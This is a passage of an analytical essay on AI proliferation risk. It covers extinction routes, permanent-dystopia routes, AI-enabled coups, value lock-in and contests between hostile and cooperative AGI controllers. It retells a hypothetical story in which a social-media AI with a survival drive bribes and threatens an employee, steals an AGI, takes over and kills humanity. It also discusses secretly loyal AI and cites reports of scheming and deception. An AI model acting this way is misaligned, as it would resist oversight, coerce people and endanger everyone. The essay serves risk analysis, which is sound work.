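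Bostrom adds two other kinds of vulnerability. In "worse global warming", many people each do something slightly harmful because they have an incentive to, and the combined harm is devastating. In "surprising strangelets", everyone agrees to use a technology whose danger nobody has noticed. The name comes from a hypothetical physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet.

### A taxonomy of omnicide

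*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies omnicides, the killing of all or almost all humans, by who intended to kill. If nobody intended to kill anyone, the omnicide is unintentional. Otherwise, it belongs to the first category in this list that applies: intended by states, by institutions, by individuals, or by AI itself. Every possible omnicide therefore falls into exactly one category.

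The five routes that matter for AI proliferation fit both schemes fairly well.

| Route to extinction | Critch and Tsimerman's category | Bostrom's closest case |
|---|---|---|
| A controller wants everyone dead | Individuals, unless the controller is a state or institution | Easy nukes |
| A war between controllers escalates | States | Safe first strike |
| Somebody carries out a threat of mass destruction | Institutions, in their example | Safe first strike, or easy nukes if small groups can make the threat |
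| A careless controller loses control of its AI | AI | Surprising strangelets if nobody saw the risk, safe first strike if rivalry made people accept it |
| Competition destroys what humans need to live | Unintentional | Worse global warming |

Critch and Tsimerman illustrate each category with a short story for people who cannot imagine how AI could kill everyone. They present the stories as possibilities rather than forecasts. A story with many steps can make an outcome seem more likely by making it vivid, even though each added step makes the story itself less likely.

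The taxonomy also appears to conflict with RAND's conclusion that extinction is not plausible unless somebody seeks it. Most of the disagreement comes from definitions. Critch and Tsimerman call an omnicide intentional if its perpetrators meant to kill some people and ended up killing nearly everyone, just as the law treats a murderer's killing of bystanders as intentional. RAND uses "intentional" to mean that somebody wanted extinction. Its definition of extinction also requires everyone to die, whereas "almost all" is enough for omnicide. A war that killed 99 per cent of humanity might therefore count as intentional omnicide, but RAND would consider it neither extinction nor an attempt at it.

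### A controller who wants everyone dead

Herd's vicious controller wants to rule, or at least to survive. Someone who wants no survivors would be rarer. Bostrom notes that Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them, but even a group that wants mass death may want its own members to live.

In Critch and Tsimerman's story, people commit atrocities in realistic simulated worlds, at first for entertainment. Talk of destroying humanity becomes normal, and a few people begin to mean it. Some want to punish humanity for genocide or for damaging the environment, while others want to end suffering or to enjoy the greatest possible power over others. They use the simulations to train themselves and their AIs and to correct flaws in their plan, then launch a coordinated global attack.

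This scenario depends mostly on the rehearsal, because complicated operations usually go wrong somewhere. Fearon argued that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike on the real target. A simulation would help only if it correctly predicted how governments and billions of frightened people would react, which seems much harder than predicting the weapon's physical effects. The attackers would also need a way to reach the isolated communities that worried RAND, and machines that could keep searching after the attackers had died.

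The threat of punishment will not stop people who are willing to die. Defenders could stop them by keeping AGI or the necessary materials out of their hands, by noticing their preparations, or by containing the attack once it started. Better AI could help defenders with each of these. Well-stocked refuges would help even if everything else failed, because the attack would have to reach all of them to cause extinction.

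### A war that escalates

A war between controllers could kill far more people than either side intended. In Critch and Tsimerman's story about states, countries first automate their mines, farms and factories. They trade less, so they have less to lose by fighting. Drones replace soldiers, and AI systems take over command of the fleets because people react too slowly. Leaders who want to look tough then program red lines into the drones. When one side crosses a line, the other side's drones respond at once, and their response crosses another line.

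Whether such a chain dies out depends on R, the average number of further violations each violation causes. If R is below 1, a single incident leads on average to 1/(1 − R) incidents in total, including the first, so an R of 0.8 means five incidents before the fighting stops. If R is 1.2, each round is a fifth larger than the one before, and the tenth round after the first is about six times as large as the first. The red lines in the story are dangerous because the excessive programmed responses push R above 1.

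A person who pauses to ask whether an incident was a mistake can bring R down again, but a country that waits for a human decision may lose to one that does not. The Global Challenges Foundation notes in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) that each military adopts AI to avoid being slower than its rivals, which leaves less time for human judgement. The foundation regards integrating AI into the command of nuclear weapons as the most serious long-term danger.

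Escalation alone would not cause extinction. If RAND is right about nuclear weapons, extinction would also require a contagious weapon, a deliberate attack on the climate, or something that kept killing after the armies collapsed. Critch and Tsimerman's story uses the last of these, with machines that go on fighting even as the people they were built to defend die out.

Governments could prevent this by designing weapons that stand down unless a living commander regularly renews their orders. But an enemy could then win by killing the commanders, so a state that feared a first strike would have reason to make sure its weapons could keep fighting without them. Governments could also act earlier, by agreeing to keep people in charge of decisions to escalate or by setting up direct lines for explaining accidents. Researchers at RAND have described several ways AI might cause a major war, but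 they think it probably won't.

### A threat that somebody carries out

A weak controller might threaten to kill everyone because it has no other way to defend itself. In Critch and Tsimerman's example, the weak party is a robotics company. Such companies have become self-sufficient and loyal mainly to their own leaders. After one retaliates without permission against a foreign intruder and attacks its own government's computers, fighting breaks out between companies and governments in many countries. Another company secretly develops a pathogen and a vaccine. The company panics at the next government attack, releases the pathogen and offers the vaccine in exchange for safety. The negotiations fail, and most people die.

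The company in the story has a poor strategy, because it destroys most of its bargaining power by carrying out the threat before it negotiates. A more careful controller would threaten first. Let C be the cost to a government of giving in, L its loss if the controller carries out the threat, and c the chance that refusal would lead to this. The government should give in when

cL > C.

If the government regards the death of everyone as a thousand times worse than giving in, it should yield once c, the chance that refusing would lead to that outcome, exceeds 0.1 per cent. Extortion on this scale can therefore work even if nobody fully believes the threat. But the chance has to be real, and it recurs with every crisis. If a government refuses one demand in twenty, and one refusal in five leads to disaster, each demand carries a 1 per cent risk. After fifty demands, the chance of at least one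 disaster is about 39 per cent.

AGI could make threats to kill everyone more credible. A human who makes such a threat may back down, but an obedient AGI would carry it out even after its controller was dead. Unbreakable commitments might help rivals keep a peace treaty, as Rendall and colleagues hope, but they would also let a blackmailer make a threat that it could not withdraw.

This route ends in extinction only if the weapon can kill everyone, including the people who made the threat, and somebody refuses the demands. Governments have the best chance of preventing it before the controller finishes the weapon or hands the decision to a machine. After that, they would have to negotiate, disable the system before it could act, or already have countermeasures, such as a stockpiled vaccine against the pathogen. Any countermeasure that saved many people would also make the threat less useful.

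### A careless controller

Herd assumes that engineers know how to make AGI obey, but not every controller will necessarily apply that knowledge. A developer might skip expensive tests, run a stolen copy without the original safeguards, or push its AI through several rounds of self-improvement before checking the result.

Sensible people might also take the risk knowingly. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed that it would not, and the first test in 1945 confirmed them. But scientists miscalculated the power of a thermonuclear test in 1954, which released the energy of 15 million tonnes of TNT instead of the 6 million they expected. Bostrom imagines that the calculations for the first bomb had given a 1 per cent chance of killing everything on Earth, and that removing the doubt would have taken ten years. The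 project's leaders might still have gone ahead, for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. Controllers racing towards superintelligence could reason the same way.

Critch and Tsimerman's story of lost control begins with a rule that AGI may not affect anyone without their consent, while less general systems operate freely. One of these less general systems, which runs a social media service, has acquired a human-like wish to survive. It bribes and frightens an employee of an AGI company into giving it a copy of the company's AGI, and together they seize the internet and many of the world's robots. Some people side with them, and a global war follows. The winners live comfortably under AI rule. Once the machines no longer need anyone to run the economy, they kill the remaining humans and use them as raw material.

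In the story, as in RAND's analysis, self-sufficiency is a necessary condition. Until robots can run power stations and build their own replacements, an AI that kills everyone also destroys itself. People might therefore stop it before deployment, when it tries to copy itself, or while it still depends on human labour. The last would be the hardest, because the AI would already have power and could keep people too contented or too poorly informed to resist.

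Vermeer notes in Scientific American that developers are already trying to make AI more autonomous and have observed systems capable of scheming and deception. This is a reason to take the risk seriously, but it does not show how likely any one developer is to lose control.

Each additional developer raises the chance of failure, though perhaps by less than simple multiplication implies. Suppose each of twelve developers has a 2 per cent chance of losing control of a dangerous AI. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is about 22 per cent, and a thirteenth developer would raise it by 1.6 percentage points. If half of each developer's risk comes from a flaw they all share, such as one in a common training method, the chance of at least one failure among the twelve is about 12 per cent, and a thirteenth would add only 0.9 points.

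Additional controllers could also help contain an escaped AI, since each would have an obedient AGI to use against it. Their success would depend on the balance between attack and defence, and on whether they trusted one another enough to act together.

### Competition that nobody stops

Extinction might also come without a war, a murderer or a rebellion. In Critch and Tsimerman's story of unintentional omnicide, AI takes over business correspondence and then most other work. Robots win legal rights, hold jobs, enter politics and become the main producers and consumers. Landowners replace farmland with solar panels and machinery, which earn more than crops, and pollution that does not harm machines increases. Humans no longer have the money or the votes to object. Machines kill those who revolt, and most of the others starve.

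The story depends on robots that own property and act for themselves. If every AI obeyed a human controller, the profits would go to the controllers, who need to eat and could afford to grow food. Competition between the controllers might impoverish or kill everyone else, but it would not obviously kill them, their families or the people they chose to protect. A few thousand such people would be enough to continue the species.

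Obedient AI would cause extinction in this way only if rivalry pushed even its owners into destroying their own means of survival. Each might allow a little more pollution, or give its machines a little more independence, because any owner that refused would fall behind. Bostrom suggests that half of humanity might take an action that slightly harms the world if doing so saved each person less than 1 per cent of a year's income. The damage would also have to be far worse than ordinary global warming, which RAND's team thought people could survive.

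This would probably be the slowest route, so people would have the most chances to stop it. Governments could tax or forbid the harmful activity, reserve land for food, or refuse to let machines own property. They would have to act while humans still controlled the law and the police. They would also have to act together, since a country that protected its farmland alone would fall behind those that did not.

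## Tracing the routes to permanent dystopia

Humanity could avoid extinction and still lose nearly everything that would make its future good. This would require a terrible social order to spread worldwide and then survive everything that has brought down past tyrannies.

If AGI obeys its controllers, permanent dystopia could arise in at least four ways. A hostile controller could defeat its rivals and rule. Frightened governments could build a system of total surveillance that somebody later abuses. A few controllers could divide the world between them. Or the controllers could remain rivals forever, leaving people with no say.

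### A hostile controller wins

The most direct route starts with a successful first strike. The winner disables the rival AGIs, seizes the factories that make advanced chips so that nobody can build another AGI, and uses machines to police the conquered countries.

A controller could also start by taking over its own country. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group or even one person might do this. Forethought, the research organization that published the report, thinks the most likely plotters are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that they could succeed even in established democracies.

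At present a usurper needs a lot of help. Even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants, as *AI-enabled coups* points out, and MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, add that these supporters can desert or overthrow a leader who disappoints them. Obedient drones and AI officials would do neither. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could make coups easier:

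- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI workers that are loyal to them personally. A president whose drones will fire on a crowd does not have to persuade any soldiers to do it.
- Somebody who helps to build an AI could give it a secret loyalty that is hard to detect. An army might use the system for years before the hidden controller gave it an order.
- A few senior people in a company or government could keep the best AI for themselves. If it surpassed every human at designing weapons, planning, persuasion and hacking, they could use it to gain power until they were ready for a coup.

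Better intent alignment would not prevent a secret loyalty, because the AI would perfectly obey the wrong person. Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to audit their systems for such loyalties, enforce rules against misuse and share frontier systems with several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that a plotter could not capture the army, the police and the courts through one hidden flaw. But sharing frontier systems can conflict with efforts to limit proliferation if it means handing over the weights.

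A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone attempting such a coup would make it very easy for disobedient AI to seize power instead, because the plotter would have to trust the AI and could not easily use people to control it. This danger does not arise under Herd's assumption that AGI obeys.

A coup captures only one country, and the new ruler might still face rivals with nuclear weapons. It might be possible to outgrow them without fighting. When two economies grow at the same steady rate, the richer one stays ahead by the same proportion. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider what happens if AI makes growth itself accelerate, so that the size of an economy at time t is

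E(t) = e^(tⁿ), with n greater than 1.

A leader ahead by a time c then has an economy e^((t + c)ⁿ − tⁿ) times as large as the follower's. If n is 2 and c is 1, the leader's economy is about 20 times as large at t = 1 and about 150 times as large at t = 2, even though both economies follow the same growth path. The leader could extend its advantage by claiming resources in space, since the Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output.

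In his chapter on totalitarianism in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan called it highly implausible that a country could keep a breakthrough from others for long enough to subjugate them, given modern communications. The small gaps between today's leading AI companies support this view, though it would be less convincing if a lead of a few months were enough to win.

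### Surveillance that outlives the emergency

A well-meaning government or coalition could reach a similar result by trying to prevent a catastrophe. For example, somebody could use an openly available AGI to make a pathogen that health agencies barely contain. The leading governments could then agree to watch every laboratory and data centre, and later everyone who might build a hidden one. Because people would still know how to make the weapon, the surveillance would continue, and years later a less scrupulous leader could inherit it.

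Bostrom describes what such a system might look like in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that sends encrypted recordings to computers. AI examines the recordings as they arrive and alerts a human officer to suspicious activity. The officer can then question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom uses this example to illustrate what stabilizing a vulnerable world might require, and he acknowledges the danger of abuse.

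The case for surveillance is strongest if a single person could destroy a city or start a pandemic, because threats of punishment would not stop the people Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", and police who responded after the attack would be too late. Surveillance could also protect against some other routes to dystopia. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that it could expose people plotting a coup.

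Bostrom tries to reconcile the system with privacy. Software would blur intimate parts of the body and could hide people's identities until an investigation needed them. Other people and machines would watch the officers for abuse. More generally, if AI examines the recordings and reveals only an alarm, most people's lives remain private from other people. Suppose the AI monitors eight billion people and raises one false alarm per million people each day. Officers would then look at 8,000 innocent people a day, and the average person would have a false alarm about once in 2,700 years. At one false alarm per thousand people each day, there would be eight million a day, and the average person would have one about every three years.

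Governments could also divide the decryption key, so that nobody could see a recording unless, say, four of five blocs agreed. But the blocs might all agree to spy on their critics, or one bloc might conquer the others and take their keys. Who decides what counts as suspicious matters more than any blurring. An AI that can recognize a person assembling a weapon can probably recognize a person organizing a protest, and the operators would only need to change its instructions.

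How long surveillance lasts may matter as much as how well it works. Suppose it cuts the yearly chance of catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and the world needs it for only ten years, until better defences replace it. Over that decade, it reduces the total risk of catastrophe by about 9 percentage points. But if governments keep it for a century, and each year there is a 0.1 per cent chance that somebody captures it and rules permanently, the total chance of capture is also about 9 per cent. If the two outcomes were equally bad, the surveillance would have almost no net benefit.

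Caplan worried that people could use exaggerated fears of doom to justify a world government, which might then turn totalitarian. He thought movements that demand great sacrifices to prevent a grave danger make totalitarianism more likely, and that history shows people underrate moderation and inaction. He granted that a small risk of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were really doomed without decisive action. The disagreement is therefore partly about the size of the original danger.

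In correspondence with Caplan, Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might guard against a totalitarian one better than today's divided world does. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically but would have at least a modest chance of becoming totalitarian, and then no free country would be left.

Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. He lowered this to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not decrease, and raised it to 25 per cent if the number fell to one. He admitted these were guesses, and he made them long before anyone could build an army of obedient machines. In a post on Econlib (2008), he said he had never lost sleep over campaigns against global warming and asteroids possibly ending in totalitarianism.

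### A few controllers divide the world

If several AGI controllers found that none could defeat the others, they might make peace on terms that could be terrible for everyone else. Each would rule its own bloc and have more to fear from its subjects, or from a new free country with its own AGI, than from the other controllers. They might therefore agree to stop anyone else from building an AGI and to return people who escape.

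Such a world would resemble Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which three totalitarian states control the Earth and constantly fight one another. Caplan thinks this would be more stable than twentieth-century totalitarianism. Officials who went abroad would see the same poverty and misery as at home, so they would not lose faith in their own system. Each state would only have to keep up with rivals nearly as stagnant as itself, and an external enemy would help it maintain enthusiasm at home.

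AGI could strengthen the agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that two countries might program their automated armies to obey a treaty, or use AI systems to enforce it, in a way each side could verify. This would help with Fearon's commitment problem, in which rivals cannot trust each other to keep a bargain. But rulers could use the same method to commit themselves to dividing the world, and that agreement could last indefinitely even if both sides came to regret it.

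This arrangement would have more ways to fail than a single world government, because one state might liberalize and make the others look bad. If each of three states had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of liberalizing in any year, the chance that at least one had done so would reach 50 per cent after about 230 years. With thirty states, it would reach 50 per cent after about 23 years. Caplan therefore regards the break-up of states as the greater danger to this kind of order. If one state fell so far behind that another could conquer it at little risk, the world would instead move closer to a single totalitarian government.

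### Rivalry without end

In the fourth route, no side wins and the rivals never agree to stop competing. Commanders who approve every move lose to those who let machines decide, and governments that slow their factories to protect citizens fall behind those that don't. Leaders therefore hand over more decisions to machines and devote a larger share of output to competing, until people have almost no influence on how the world develops.

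Drawing on work by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, MacAskill and Moorhouse call one route to permanent dystopia "value erosion". Competition has often benefited people because companies needed workers and customers, and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work and the fighting, competition no longer gives anyone a reason to serve human needs. Competition may also favor the least scrupulous, since those who accept more danger or ignore ethical limits grow faster.

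Even a small difference in growth could lead a government to cut spending on its people. Suppose two powers start with economies of equal size. One reinvests all its output and grows by 30 per cent a year, while the other spends some of its output on its people and grows by 27 per cent. The first economy is 26 per cent larger than the second after ten years and twice as large after thirty. A government that expected to fall behind in this way might make the cuts long before it was in any immediate danger.

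This route could occur even if every AGI obeyed its controller. Each AGI would stop fighting if told to, but no controller could safely give the order unless the others did too. People would not necessarily be poor, since even 1 per cent of an economy a thousand times as large as today's would be ten times what the world now produces. For the result to be a dystopia, people would have to lose even that share to competition, or losing all say over the future would have to be bad enough by itself.

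AI might also make a settlement easier to reach. Negotiators often hide information because revealing it would weaken their position, which can prevent a deal. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that rivals could give their secrets to AI delegates, which would negotiate, report only the agreement and forget the rest. Rivals who could build and trust such delegates could negotiate an end to the contest, if they still had enough influence over their own governments to do so.

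### Why past tyrannies fell

A dystopia reached by any route would be permanent only if its rulers, unlike those of earlier tyrannies, never lost power. Orwell listed four ways in which a ruling group can lose power: foreigners conquer it, the masses revolt, a strong and discontented middle group forms, or the rulers lose the confidence to rule.

Conquest ended Nazi Germany. Caplan thinks Hitler, who faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator, could otherwise have ruled for life. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their regimes then became less brutal because their successors were unwilling to continue as before. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping moved China towards a market economy. The Soviet Union collapsed after its leaders appointed Gorbachev, a reformer.

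Caplan argues that succession, rather than poor performance, was the main threat to these systems. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people to death, and the reforms came when conditions were comparatively good. In his view, a regime that trades and exchanges ideas with free countries exposes its future leaders to evidence that people live better elsewhere. Isolation keeps leaders loyal for longer, but the regime falls behind and eventually becomes easy to conquer.

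A world government would not face this dilemma, because there would be no free countries to learn from or fall behind, so it could stagnate safely. Caplan's explanation is plausible but not established, because his evidence comes from a handful of regimes and he counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically a single case.

### How AGI could preserve a regime

Obedient AGI could help rulers counter each of the four threats to their power that Orwell identified. Rulers who had disabled their rivals would not have to fear foreign conquest. Automated police could put down a revolt, and automated officials would leave no discontented middle group with the power to act. The fourth threat is that the rulers themselves lose the confidence and will to govern.

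Surveillance would help totalitarian regimes less than one might expect. Caplan points out that after Stalin, the Soviet Union kept its people in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, without Orwell's two-way television screens. A totalitarian regime most needs to find secret sceptics among its own officials, and brain scans or reliable lie detectors might expose them. Drugs or genetic engineering might make people more docile, though Caplan notes that this could also make a regime less violent, as in Huxley's *Brave New World*. Medicine that prevented ageing might spare the ruler from needing a successor.

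*AGI and Lock-In*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, examines how AGI offers another way to avoid a succession crisis. A human successor may reject the founder's aims, but engineers can store an AI's values exactly, copy them and check the copies for errors. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to how constitutions and scriptures have helped institutions survive for centuries. A regime could keep a snapshot of a perfectly loyal AI and regularly replace its workforce with fresh copies.

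The checking can be extremely reliable. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that any given copy becomes corrupted, and engineers restore the damaged copies by majority vote. With three copies, the vote fails only if at least two are corrupted in the same year, which has a probability of about

3 × 0.001² = 3 in a million.

With seven copies, at least four would have to fail at once, and the probability drops to about 35 in a trillion. This assumes the copies fail independently, but an enemy who found a way to alter one might be able to alter them all.

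Intent alignment is also not enough for exact storage, because an intent-aligned AGI obeys its controller, and when the controller dies somebody has to take over. To avoid this succession problem, the controller must live indefinitely or give the AGI fixed aims that it will pursue even if later people order otherwise. Engineers working on value alignment also want an AI that can refuse orders, though they want it to act on good values. If they succeed, a dying tyrant could use the same technique to make an AGI keep pursuing the tyrant's aims.

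### How long a regime could last

A regime does not need to be invulnerable to last for a long time, but the chance of its falling has to be very small. If that chance is h every year, the probability that it survives for t years is (1 − h)^t, and its half-life, the time by which it has an even chance of having fallen, is

ln 2 / −ln(1 − h).

| Chance of falling each year | Half-life |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6 years |
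| 1% | 69 years |
| 0.1% | 693 years |
| 0.01% | 6,931 years |
| 0.00007%, or 7 in 10 million | about 1 million years |

A regime with a 1 per cent chance of falling each year has only about a 0.004 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need to keep the combined risk from revolts, coups, software faults, natural disasters and everything else below about 7 in 10 million a year. If there were ten equally likely causes of collapse, each would need to have a yearly chance below about 7 in 100 million.

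No human institution has come close to this. Copying could plausibly keep the corruption of stored values below that level, but nobody has shown that a whole society could be so reliable. A thousand years of stability would be weak evidence that a regime would last for a million, because a regime with a 0.3 per cent chance of falling each year would still have about a 5 per cent chance of surviving its first thousand.

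However, the chance of falling need not stay the same. A new regime might face many dangers while it still had rivals and human soldiers, then remove them one by one. If its yearly chance of falling started at 1 per cent and halved every twenty years, it would have about a 75 per cent chance of never falling. It would face far more risk in its first century than in the next million years. This result depends on the risk continuing to shrink rather than stopping at some level that nobody could reduce.

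### Doubts about permanence

According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, the regime would first have to dominate much of the world, and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, regards several of these steps as unlikely. If each of the four steps had an independent 30 per cent chance of success, the chance of all four succeeding would be less than 1 per cent. They would not be independent, though, because an AGI good enough to defeat foreign rivals would probably also be good at suppressing resistance. Progress towards one step should therefore raise the estimated chance of the others.

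Rivals may survive in places the regime cannot reach, and the regime might create new rivals by expanding into space. MacAskill and Moorhouse think star systems may be easier to defend than to attack, because of the distances between them and because a cloud of dust could destroy anything arriving near the speed of light. This would help a regime keep the systems it had settled, but it would also make a rebellious colony hard to reconquer, and news of the rebellion would take years to arrive. To prevent this, the regime could send only loyal copies of its AI or forbid distant settlement altogether.

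Splits could also begin at the centre. If several people share control, each may want the AGI to obey only them, and the first to achieve this could remove the others. Identical AIs with the same fixed aims have less to disagree about, but they share the same weaknesses, so one mistake or successful attack could disable all of them. A regime could guard against this by using different kinds of AI, but these would be more likely to disagree.

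An AI's values can drift even if the stored copy of them never changes. An AI that must protect "the nation" forever will eventually have to decide whether that includes digital minds, people with altered genes or colonists who have never seen Earth. Its designers could give it examples and a method for resolving new cases, but they could not foresee them all. A living ruler could correct the AI's mistakes, but somebody might then persuade the ruler to change course, which would weaken the lock-in. Drift might also lead to another bad social order rather than to freedom.

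A regime could also fall because of a disaster it failed to notice. People in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news, and Caplan cites Stalin's refusal to believe overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. An obedient AGI would have no such fear, so it might correct one of the main weaknesses of tyranny, though Stalin's case suggests that a ruler might ignore its warnings.

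Some people who take lock-in seriously are uncertain about it too. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, a blogger who had argued that AI could lead to societies stable for billions of years lists this claim among the weakest parts of the argument and calls the main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". Claims about such long periods depend on technologies that do not exist and threats that nobody has thought of.

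However, the argument may not require strict permanence. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that if a successful revolution against a global totalitarian regime remained possible but very unlikely, humanity would keep its potential but still lose most of the future's expected value. A forecaster can therefore doubt that any regime would last a million years and still give considerable weight to one that lasts thousands, especially if it uses that time to decide who settles space and what values they take with them.

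## Comparing hostile and cooperative controllers

Several routes to catastrophe begin with a hostile controller defeating everyone else, and Herd expects the most ruthless controller to win. This is far from obvious, because most of the world's people and wealth would probably be on the other side. The outcome also depends on which controller wins. Someone who enjoys cruelty would make a very different world from someone who only wants to be rich, and even a well-meaning victor might make a bad one.

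### Copying a rival's strategy

Mathematicians use "strategy-stealing" arguments to prove results about games, such as that the second player in noughts and crosses cannot have a method that always wins. If such a method existed, the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same method, since an extra move never does harm in this game. Both players would then win, which is impossible.

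AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano applied the idea to AIs with their own goals in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He assumed that whatever such an AI might do to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could do something analogous and gain a similar amount of "flexible influence", or power that its holder can later use for any purpose.

The assumption is reassuring if it also holds for hostile controllers. Suppose a hostile controller has a tenth of the world's resources and uses its AGI to trade shares and build factories that build more factories. Cooperative controllers with the other nine tenths can do the same, and should end up with about nine tenths of the influence. They do not have to copy each move as it happens, because the assumption is only that an equally good strategy exists.

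Christiano assumed this for the sake of argument and described ways it could fail. People may care less about the distant future than their rivals do, which would give the rivals a one-time advantage. He was particularly worried that people would hand their resources to an AI that seemed like a good choice but had the wrong aims. If AGI were obedient, people might instead hand their resources to a leader who seemed trustworthy but had the wrong aims.

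Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, objected in the comments that an AI that defers to its users will also respect their mistakes. Users who cannot understand a complicated strategy may be unable to copy it. Christiano replied that they could simply tell their AI to gather resources and keep them under the users' control. The objection is much weaker if every AGI is obedient, because a hostile controller also has to give orders and can make mistakes. However, one ruthless person can tell an AGI to do whatever it takes, while an alliance of governments may want lawyers and generals to review every step.

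First strikes are a bigger problem for the assumption because victims who have lost their AGIs cannot copy the attack. The cooperative side would have to strike first, which means discovering that the hostile controller exists, finding its machines and attacking without proof of what it intends.

Strategy-stealing also works best in games where one side's loss is the other's gain, but in a war between AGI controllers both sides can lose. A forum commenter showed why this matters with a game in which a cooperative controller A and a hostile controller B value the possible outcomes as follows.

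| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Ruin for both | 0 | 0 |

A moves first and can attack, wait or surrender. An attack gives the attacker a 60 per cent chance of winning and a 40 per cent chance of ruining both sides. If A waits, B gets the same three choices. If both wait, each has an even chance of winning.

B would attack on its turn, because attacking is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to it and waiting is worth only 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A can foresee this, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A. Attacking is worth 1.8 to A and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders, even though it has the same options as B and moves first.

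If A valued life under B at only 1, surrendering would be worth 1 and waiting 0.6, so A would attack and accept a 40 per cent chance of ruin. A does not wait in either case. B has the stronger position because ruin is no worse for B than A's victory, whereas A has something to lose.

### What each side brings to the contest

A hostile controller can prepare in secret, choose when to strike, break laws that bind the defenders, and use weapons that kill bystanders. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a forum post, describes how fanatics have used this freedom. It defines fanatics as people who are absolutely certain of their beliefs, hate an enemy group and will use any means against it. In its examples, the Soviet Union ran a vast biological weapons programme, and Iran sent child soldiers into human wave attacks. North Korea probably spends around a quarter of its national income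 on its armed forces and nuclear programme, even though many of its people are malnourished.

People are also more likely to believe a fanatic's threats, which helps in bargaining, but less likely to believe his promises, which makes it harder to keep allies. Stalin and Hitler cooperated for almost two years before Hitler broke their pact and invaded the Soviet Union. Different kinds of fanatic also tend to regard one another as enemies, and they despise moderates. Cooperative controllers can more easily pool their computers, warn one another about software flaws and trade.

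The cooperative side also starts with more resources. According to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, liberal democracies produce about 75 per cent of the world's output. They also attract talent. Nazi Germany drove out many of its best scientists, some of whom then helped to defeat it, and rejected relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics". A controller that required its AGI to agree with its doctrines might similarly get poor advice. Fanatical regimes have partly overcome this handicap by letting some scientists ignore the ideology and by stealing technology from freer countries.

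An alliance helps most when its members fight together. Suppose ten controllers have equal numbers of drones and one attacks the other nine. In Lanchester's model of combat, where strength rises with the square of numbers, the attacker's drones must be more than 81 times as effective to beat the other nine fighting as a single fleet. If the attacker can fight them one at a time, its drones need to be only just over nine times as effective.

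The benefits of trade and good science take time to build up. If trade made the cooperative side's economy grow two percentage points faster than its rival's, the ratio between the two economies would take about 35 years to double. AGI could greatly shorten this, but a growth advantage would still be nearly useless in a week-long war. The balance therefore depends on whether the contest is a short war or a long economic competition.

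| Condition | Side it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One surprise attack can settle the contest | Hostile | Allies have no time to combine their forces |
| Weapons are cheap and easy to hide | Hostile | Superior resources matter less, and nobody knows whom to stop |
| The contest requires years of heavy industry | Cooperative | Allies can outproduce the attacker and see its factories |
| Victims can survive an attack and identify the attacker | Cooperative | The others can retaliate together |
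| The leading controller is cooperative and well ahead | Cooperative | It can protect the others, if it chooses to |

Fanatics have been much better at taking power within countries than at winning wars between them. Nazi Germany and imperial Japan struck first, then lost a long industrial war to a larger alliance. Lenin, Mao and the leaders of Iran's revolution all took power by force, and *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that most fanatics who have ruled came to power through coups or revolutions. In such struggles, secrecy, devotion and willingness to kill may matter more than national wealth. Hostile controllers would therefore benefit if AGI made wars between states more like coups.

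### How many hostile controllers it takes

Let h be the chance that any given controller is hostile. If controllers are independent and there are n of them, the chance that at least one is hostile is

1 − (1 − h)^n.

The table uses an h of 5 per cent to show how the danger depends on what a hostile controller needs to win.

| What a hostile victory requires | 1 controller | 10 controllers | 50 controllers |
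|---|---|---|---|
| At least one hostile controller | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| A hostile controller in the lead | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| More hostile controllers than cooperative ones | 5% | about 3 in a million | effectively zero |

In the first row, one attack can defeat everyone. In the second, only the leader can win, and my one assumption about it is that it is no more likely to be hostile than the others. In the third, controllers are equally strong and the larger side always wins. The same hostile minority among fifty controllers is therefore almost certain to ruin the world or almost certain to fail, depending on whether attack beats defence.

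The truth probably lies between these cases, because a hostile controller might try to win and fail. If each hostile controller independently had a 20 per cent chance of success, the risk would be 1 per cent with one controller, about 10 per cent with ten and 39 per cent with fifty. But having more rivals might make success harder. If each hostile controller's chance of success were 1/n, where n is the number of controllers, the total risk would stay near 5 per cent for any n. Adding controllers makes a hostile victory more likely only if each one's chance of success falls more slowly than 1/n.

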